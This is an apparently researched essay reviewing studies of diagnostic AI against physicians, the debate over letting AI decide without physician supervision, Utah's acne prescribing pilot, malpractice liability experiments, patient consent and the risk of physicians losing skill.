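Accuracy is also harder to measure with real patients. For 52 of the 98, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, often because the problem was one that goes away by itself. These unconfirmed diagnoses usually came from the clinician, so AMIE could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a mistaken clinician, or right for making the same mistake. Its accuracy was still high for the 46 patients with a confirming test, so agreement with the clinician probably doesn't explain most of the result.

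The researchers also found that AMIE became more confident as conversations went on, whether or not its final list was correct, so a clinician could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

The study was not randomized and was designed mainly to test safety. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, though in one case they corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger study that would randomize consenting patients across the United States and compare AI in virtual care with standard practice.

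### Tests in which the AI had no lead

Experienced dermatologists scored slightly higher than AI in a test that included rare and atypical skin lesions. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that dermatologists with more than ten years' experience correctly sorted 74.2% of lesions into nine categories. The best AI, an image-only version of PanDerm, scored 72.2%, and the 652 participating physicians averaged 65.9%. Although the headline describes the study as "real-world", the physicians classified standardized cases on a test platform and did not see patients. The number of cases is 1,117 in this article but 100 in cancer.fr's *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*.

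PanDerm did better than the physicians on the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 compared with 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malignant lesions correctly identified and the share of benign lesions correctly identified. PanDerm was right about 94% of benign lesions, so it must have caught only about 70% of the malignant ones. The physicians caught more, but given their average of 0.65, they must have wrongly suspected more than 40% of the benign lesions, which is usually safer than missing malignant ones.

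More information did not help PanDerm either. A version that also received clinical photographs and patient details scored only 66.3% on the nine categories. The researchers attributed this partly to the photographs being unlike those in its training data. PanDerm is a specialized image model, so these scores are not evidence of how well a current chatbot would do.

In a rheumatology trial, a language model working alone did not outscore physicians. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three short vignettes. Prof. Valmed, a medical chatbot that European regulators have cleared for sale, put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of attempts when working alone. Physicians using it also scored 33.3%, and those working in their usual way scored 35.0%. The assisted physicians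 took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

Three vignettes are far too few to rank Prof. Valmed against rheumatologists. A chatbot that always solved one of them and always missed the other two would score 33.3%. MedPage Today does not name the underlying model, so we can't tell which generation of models the result reflects. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every medical AI on the market performs as well as the best models in published trials.

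The comparison can also depend on which physician takes part. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, three language models outscored an attending physician, who was right 80% of the time, but did worse than a chief physician on clinical reasoning. The study had one physician at each level, so the difference between them could reflect the two individuals as much as their seniority.

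A chatbot's high score when working alone may not carry over to patients who consult it themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Working alone, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using these models did so in only about a third of cases, no better than people using whatever source they liked.

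Like the physicians in the vignette trials, the participants had the scenario in front of them, but they lacked the medical training to know which details to type in or which suggestion to believe. The score of a model working alone therefore depends on someone competent supplying the case and reading the answer. AMIE partly avoided this problem in the Boston clinic by leading the interview itself. However, the 90% there measures how often AMIE's list included the right diagnosis, and the study did not test whether patients could have picked it from the list.

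A chatbot can also do well at naming diseases and badly at judging how urgent they are. UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers collected 960 responses to variations of 60 vignettes. ChatGPT Health recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions as emergencies, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

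### Which tasks the evidence covers

Most of the language models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The AI's lead on written cases has probably grown, because o1-preview already did much better than GPT-4 on several of the same tasks. The effect of newer models in a clinic is less clear. They might produce better lists of possible diagnoses and more practical plans, but a clinician would still be the only one to examine the patient.

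In the table, "real cases" means the AI worked from patients' actual records or with patients themselves. The AI may also have been better on some tasks in the last group, but these studies did not show it.

| AI superiority | Task and comparison group | AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown on real cases | Listing diagnoses from emergency records at the first two stages, against two internists | o1 | Brodeur and colleagues |
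| Shown on real cases | Naming the main diagnosis from emergency records, against junior physicians | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Grok 3 | *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* |
| Shown on real cases, with a simulated patient | Choosing tests and diagnosing eight diseases, against physicians who were not emergency specialists | MIRA (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | Ferber and colleagues |
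| Shown only on vignettes | Documenting diagnostic reasoning and planning management | o1-preview | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Shown only with actors | Interviewing and diagnosing by text chat, against primary care physicians | Earlier versions of AMIE | *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* |
| Not shown | Listing diagnoses from emergency records at admission | o1 | Brodeur and colleagues |
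| Not shown | Including cannot-miss diagnoses at triage (vignettes) | o1-preview | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Not shown | Diagnosing clinic patients, against clinicians who could see the AI's list | AMIE (Gemini 2.5) | Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues |
| Not shown | Sorting skin lesions into nine categories, against experienced dermatologists | PanDerm (image model) | Dermatology Times |
| Not shown | Diagnosing three rheumatology vignettes | Prof. Valmed | MedPage Today |

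## Who should have the final decision

In August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, argued that AI working alone will probably soon give better care than physicians who supervise it, at least in work that requires only thinking. It was written by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla, who runs the online clinic Curai Health; and Neal's father, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. The same week, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, released a framework that keeps physicians in charge.

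### The argument for AI without a supervising physician

The essay's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models already match or beat physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. Their lead will probably grow, because models are improving quickly and physicians who rely on AI may lose skill.
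3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. So AI alone will probably do these tasks better than a physician who uses or supervises it.

The paper predicts that AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, excluding surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the paper calls its conclusion "unsettling" but probable.

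The evidence for the first premise is uneven. Two of the comparisons cited for diagnosis put physicians at a disadvantage, as Medical Economics describes them. One compared OpenAI's o3 with internists who had not yet looked anything up. In the other, on a set of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no colleagues, textbooks or internet. The evidence cited for information gathering includes AMIE's text chats with actors. Physician judges rated AMIE's questions about the patient's complaint favorably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the comparison physicians.

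A 2023 randomized trial is closer to the proposal because an AI changed patients' treatment. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. But adjusting a dose toward a known target is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

The evidence offered for the third premise is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, a review of 52 clinical studies, and the history of chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone were better than the best teams of people and programs. Chess helps show how an expert's contribution can fall to zero or below. But medicine differs from chess because a medical AI may lack the fact that matters most, while a chess program has complete information about the board.

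In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel supports the third premise by arguing that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Such an AI makes ten mistakes among 10,000 patients. A physician who catches all ten but also replaces 0.2% of the AI's right answers with wrong ones adds about 20 mistakes. To do more good than harm, the physician would have to override fewer than about one in 1,000 right answers. None of the diagnostic trials found an AI close to 99.9% accurate, but by the same reasoning, overrides become harder to justify as AI improves.

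### Why removing every override does not follow

Even if all three premises are true, a hospital might do better by restricting overrides than by abolishing them. Suppose that physicians override an AI in 55 of 1,000 cases, and that in each of these one of the two is right:

| Why the physician disagrees | Overrides | Physician right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a fact the AI lacked | 15 | 9 | 6 |
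| Reads the same facts differently | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 19 | 36 |

These physicians do worse than the AI alone, as expected from the third premise, and preventing them from ever overriding it would add 17 right answers. Preventing only the overrides in the second row would add 20. The meta-analysis can't show which policy is better, because most of the people in its studies were free to override anything.

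These numbers are invented, and a real hospital might find no group of overrides worth keeping. In the dermatology study, physicians' overrides lost more correct diagnoses than they saved, even where the physicians saw no support for the AI's answer. To check its own overrides, a hospital would have to record why its physicians disagree with the AI and count how often each is right.

A reader commenting on an essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad raises a related objection. In most trials, someone has already checked the facts of the case, so a physician can correct only the AI's reasoning. In a clinic, the record may be wrong. The commenter reports seeing one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. Physicians might therefore help an AI a good deal in a clinic by noticing false information, even if they add nothing on a vignette. This is plausible, but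 the commenter goes too far in treating fact-gathering as something AI can't do. MIRA, for example, chose its own tests and still diagnosed more simulated patients correctly than physicians did.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler make a similar reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), where Robert Wachter, a physician and author of a book on AI in health care, published their response to his criticism. Wachter had cited the study by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public got poor results from chatbots that did well alone. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness from a script. One participant described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", and Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a patient in that much pain would not do this. They are right that the study did not test patients describing their own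 symptoms, but that doesn't show that real patients would describe them well.

They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI interviewed patients online and recommended treatment before a physician saw them. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's, even though the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations. This is better evidence than another vignette trial. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the study compared the quality of the recommendations, which may not reflect how the patients fared.

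The cardiologist Eric Topol says that the essay's case "remains unproven" because the studies it cites did not examine real-world medicine. The authors mostly concede this. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals have run few real-world tests partly because nobody has settled who would approve autonomous AI, pay for it or answer for its mistakes. He may be right about why there are so few tests, but the essay's case still needs evidence from them.

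Two of the authors, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, could profit if readers agree with them. Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai, and Neal Khosla has written that Curai's mission was to prove that AI could outperform people at medicine's core thinking. Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would like an author without such interests to write a rebuttal to each. The AMA also has an interest, since it represents physicians, whose work is at stake. These interests are a good reason to check which comparisons each side chooses, but they don't affect whether physicians correct more answers than they make wrong when they override the AI.

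### The case for physician authority

The AMA calls AI "augmented intelligence" to emphasize that it should assist physicians. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, says AI should support physicians' decisions and not replace them. According to Southwick, the AMA's new framework makes physicians responsible for balancing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

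In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency room to leave them to a language model. Most people probably would not, but they would need staff for blood tests, monitoring and perhaps a procedure, whoever makes the diagnosis. Whyte argues more convincingly that performing a diagnostic test is only part of practicing medicine, so an AI that scores higher on the test has not shown that it can do the rest.

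Accountability is a reason for physicians to keep the final decision even if AI is more accurate. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses physicians at diagnosis, but argue that a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of treatment and answer for the outcome. They think AI can't take on these responsibilities, however accurate it becomes.

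A person can be responsible for a decision without making it. A medical director can approve a vaccination protocol and remain responsible for it while nurses give thousands of injections without consulting the director. Similarly, a physician could be responsible for an AI's prescribing rules and performance without approving each prescription. Accountability requires that someone be able to explain, correct and stop the AI, but it doesn't obviously require a physician to make the final decision for every patient.

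Patients' values are a reason to give the final decision to the patient, although they are also commonly given as another reason to leave it to the physician. Two people with the same diagnosis may reasonably want different treatments, and no accuracy score can show which of them is right. An AI could also ask patients what they want, so physicians have a special claim only if they are better than the AI at finding this out and helping patients choose.

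Physicians may also understand patients better because they know them or can see them. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026), the neurologist Lee Schwamm describes a patient who woke up dizzy with a "dead" arm. "Dizzy" could mean faint or that the room was spinning, and a "dead" arm could be numb or weak. Schwamm can prick the arm to find out. He says a chatbot cannot get such information itself, but chatbots can now ask patients these questions, even though they cannot examine them.

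The case for requiring a physician every time is weaker when patients have trouble seeing one. Isaac Kohane, who chairs Harvard's department of biomedical informatics, told Kolata that he couldn't find a primary care practice in Boston that would take a new colleague as a patient. For someone who would otherwise wait six months to see a physician, an AI might be worth having even if it were somewhat worse than a physician with AI.

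Wachter's position is between those of the AMA and Emanuel. He thinks AI will often make better decisions when someone supplies the facts, and that physicians "may sometimes get in the way". He also expects AI to learn to find the important facts in a messy real case. But he ranks care from a physician with AI highest, and describes care from AI alone as the "economy class" of medicine. He compares physicians to a hotel doorman, who also does things outside his job description that the hotel may notice only after replacing him with an automatic door.

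Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They cite estimates that US physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living at home receive drugs listed in guidelines as inappropriate for their age. These figures show that the current system does a lot of harm, but not how much of it an AI would prevent. They also leave open the point of Wachter's doorman comparison, that losing the physician might cause other harms that nobody has measured.

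Despite his objection, Wachter supports some autonomous AI. *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors*, a critical blog post, describes his proposal with Bergman and Emanuel to license AI that diagnoses, recommends treatment and triages patients without a clinician reviewing each case. One can therefore expect physicians to add value in much of medicine and still support letting an AI work alone where it is licensed.

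Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reports that US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Physicians objected strongly. A second opinion leaves the decision with the patient and physician, so Kennedy's claim, even if true, would not be a reason to let AI decide.

### Better process or better health

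Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, raises an objection to the essay that also applies to its opponents. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he points out that hospitals have spent decades measuring quality by structures, processes and outcomes. A process is something staff do, such as ordering a recommended test, and an outcome is what happens to the patient. Some processes turned out to predict outcomes well, but hospitals widely adopted others despite weak evidence that they helped patients.

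Most studies that favor AI measure processes, such as whether the AI names the right disease. In Ranji's example, a trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model improved clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the main outcome, how often treatment failed.

The Kenyan trial tested clinicians using AI, so it is not direct evidence against AI alone. Its results are at least as much a problem for the view that a physician with AI is the safest arrangement. A better diagnosis may not help a patient who can't afford the drug, would have recovered anyway, or has a disease with no good treatment. Ideally, a trial would compare patients' health when AI makes the final decision and when a physician using AI does, but no trial described so far has done this for diagnosis.

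### Rules that divide authority

Hospitals can assign the final decision differently for different tasks. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy and assigns a level to each action an AI takes in a particular workflow.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Supplies information | Explains how an acne cream works |
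| A1 | Gives advice | Suggests a cream to the physician |
| A2 | Prepares an action for a person to approve | Writes the prescription and waits |
| A3 | Acts within fixed limits without approval of each case | Sends a prescription for a cream on an approved list |
| A4 | Manages care over time and adapts | Changes the treatment as the skin responds |

The biggest change in authority comes between A2 and A3, when the AI no longer needs someone's permission for each patient. The same chatbot could have A3 authority over mild acne and only A1 authority over a changing mole. Liu and Liu don't think every hospital should work toward A4, and they would lower an AI's level when the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

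Some clinics already divide work between AI and staff. The gastroenterologist John Pandolfino told Kolata about GERDBot, a program he built for people with symptoms of acid reflux. It questions patients and sends those with signs of serious disease to him right away. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant calls the others within a week. The bot decides who sees the specialist first, but people still diagnose and prescribe. Patients used to wait as long as six months, so the benefit may be large. The bot's safety depends on how often it mistakes a serious case for a mild one.

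Another option is to let physicians override the AI only after recording a reason and, if the disagreement continues, asking a second physician. For example, a 70-year-old woman has had headaches for two weeks, and her jaw hurts when she chews. Her physician suspects a dental problem because she had a tooth out ten days ago. The AI, working from the notes, suggests giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness.

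The physician writes down the tooth extraction as her reason for disagreeing with the AI. The notes didn't mention it, so she adds it, leaves out her own diagnosis, and runs the case again in a new session. The AI still ranks arteritis first, because the headaches began before the extraction. She and the AI now disagree about how to interpret the same facts, so the case goes to a second physician, who sees both diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI.

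Suppose that in past disagreements of this kind, the AI was right three times as often as the physician, and that a second physician picks the right diagnosis 70% of the time. If the second physician sides with the first, the odds that they are right are:

1/3 × 0.7/0.3 ≈ 0.78, a probability of 44%

The AI is slightly more likely to be right even when two physicians agree on a different answer. If the second physician sides with the AI, the first physician's chance of being right falls to about 13%. These figures assume that the two physicians make independent mistakes. If they tend to make the same ones, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right. Under these assumptions, a hospital that gave the second physician the deciding vote would overrule the AI too often.

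In this case the vote should not change the immediate treatment. Even with a 56% chance of arteritis, delaying treatment would put the woman's sight at far too much risk, so she should start steroids at once and have a biopsy soon afterwards. The recorded reason becomes useful when the biopsy result arrives. After a few hundred such cases, the hospital could tell whether its physicians are usually right when they cite a missing fact, and whether the second reader is worth the time.

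### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a gradual transfer of authority from physicians to an AI. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), reports that the state let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, starting October 5. The company says this is a first for the US. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common chronic-condition medications, where someone else had already chosen the drug.

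Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and oversight loosens in three stages:

- **First 100 patients.** A physician approves every prescription.
- **Up to the 500th patient.** A physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them.
- **After that.** A physician checks a weekly sample.

On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI moves from A2 to A3 after the 100th patient. From then on, a physician who disagrees is too late to stop the prescription, though the patient can still change treatment. After the 500th patient, no physician will look at most patients' cases unless something goes wrong.

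These samples are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake in 3% of cases, it would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 patients. If it made no serious mistakes in 500 patients, the highest plausible rate would fall to about 0.6%. Weekly samples take longer to reveal a problem. If one prescription in 200 were harmful and the physician checked 20 a week, each week's sample would have less than a 10% chance of including a harmful one.

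These calculations assume that the physician recognizes every mistake. A physician's approval of a prescription shows only that the physician and the AI agree, and both may be wrong. Following up on patients would also show whether the creams worked, which patients had bad reactions, and which never had acne. Learning this way carries little risk for a mild skin condition, but the same schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy, where a mistake in 0.6% of cases could kill people before anyone noticed a pattern.

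### What juries think of physicians who reject AI advice

A physician who overrides an AI may also worry about a lawsuit. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a physician whose patient had ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version of the scenario.

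*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. A physician who rejected one of the two doses gave the other.

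| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

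In every row, people rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Legal scholars had feared that courts would punish physicians for following AI advice that departed from standard care. These ratings suggest that rejecting the advice gives physicians little or no protection. The AI's influence on Americans was much smaller in 2023 than in 2020, but the two studies recruited participants differently, so attitudes may not have changed that much.

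Mock jurors also penalized radiologists for disagreeing with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock trials run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, and 78.7% did when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. Both shares were lower when the AI had missed the problem too. Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes reduced the penalty. In a Brown University (2025) article, Bernstein attributes the penalty to people assuming that AI "gets everything perfect".

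The way the radiologist used the AI also affected how mock jurors judged the missed brain bleed. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered the case. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, the patient received a drug for clots, which is dangerous for someone with a bleed.

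Reading a scan twice may be good practice, but the patient in this scenario suffered the same brain damage either way. Jurors apparently still gave the radiologist credit for care. Recording a reason for an override might have a similar effect, so hospitals may require it for legal protection whether or not it improves diagnosis.

All these experiments used short written scenarios, without opposing experts or jury deliberation. They also began with a harmed patient, and most patients who do well never sue, so the experiments can't show how often overriding an AI leads to a lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician who is extremely confident that the AI's advice is dangerous should reject it despite the legal incentive, since preventing the harm also prevents the lawsuit.

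Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology study, thinks the legal incentive discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI and leads to unnecessary scans. If the AI is usually right, fear of a lawsuit might also lead some physicians to better decisions. But physicians face the same pressure whether or not they have a good reason to disagree, so it is a poor way to decide which overrides to allow.

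### Responsibility without control

Formally leaving the final decision to a physician can protect an AI developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death after a program screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to physicians. Developers therefore have a reason to insist on a physician's approval even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

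In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a physician who learned to trust an AI because it was right the last 20 times, if it then makes a mistake. In McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*, Shefali Patil similarly complains that physicians are now supposed to interpret perfectly a technology its creators can't fully explain.

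In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals and insurers to be responsible when a product they require causes harm. It argues that a physician may have no way of knowing that an AI used an outdated diagnosis or incomplete lab results.

This is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the AMA's insistence that physicians stay in charge. If physicians should have the final decision because they answer for the outcome, a law that relieves them of liability weakens that argument. The AMA could reply that physicians should answer only for what they can check. That would be fair to physicians, but their approval would then protect patients only from the mistakes physicians can check for. Someone else has to monitor the AI for other mistakes, no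 matter who makes the final decision.

### Consent and the survival of skill

Accuracy data can establish whether physicians who override a particular AI on a particular task correct more errors than they introduce. The data can also show which reasons for overriding tend to be good, but not what patients are entitled to know or refuse.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that patients have a right to know when AI has meaningfully shaped a diagnosis. Courts already treat a change of surgeon or a trainee's participation as relevant to consent, and a patient may want to know about a substitute even if the substitute is just as good. The proposed rule would not give patients a veto over AI or a right to human-only care, so it leaves open what happens when a patient objects. Where the AI is more accurate, a hospital could reasonably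 warn the patient that refusing it carries a risk, as it would for any other refusal of care.

People may also be, as Emanuel told Southwick, "more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". If an AI would cause fewer deaths than physicians, acting on this attitude would lead to more deaths. Better accuracy data might change some people's minds, but others may care about having a person who can apologize or lose a license.

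A trial that measures accuracy over an hour or a week can't show whether physicians will keep the skills they need to supervise AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They analyzed 1,443 colonoscopies that physicians performed without AI in the three months before or after its introduction. Physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

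Physicians may have come to rely on the AI to spot growths and looked less carefully without it. But the study was not randomized, so the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from reasoning about a list of symptoms, and physicians might lose one much faster than the other.

If the effect is real and extends to diagnosis, it supports both sides. Emanuel and his coauthors can argue that physicians will become even worse at correcting AI, which makes their overrides harder to defend. Their critics can argue that hospitals should keep the practice that keeps physicians competent. Even Emanuel wants some physicians who can work without AI, in case a power cut or cyberattack takes it offline.

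Hospitals could maintain physicians' diagnostic skills by having them write their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's in some cases. This would take time, but it need not reduce accuracy, because the physician would still see the AI's answer before treating the patient. If the hospital kept comparing physicians' first answers with what the patients turned out to have, it could also tell whether its physicians were getting worse.
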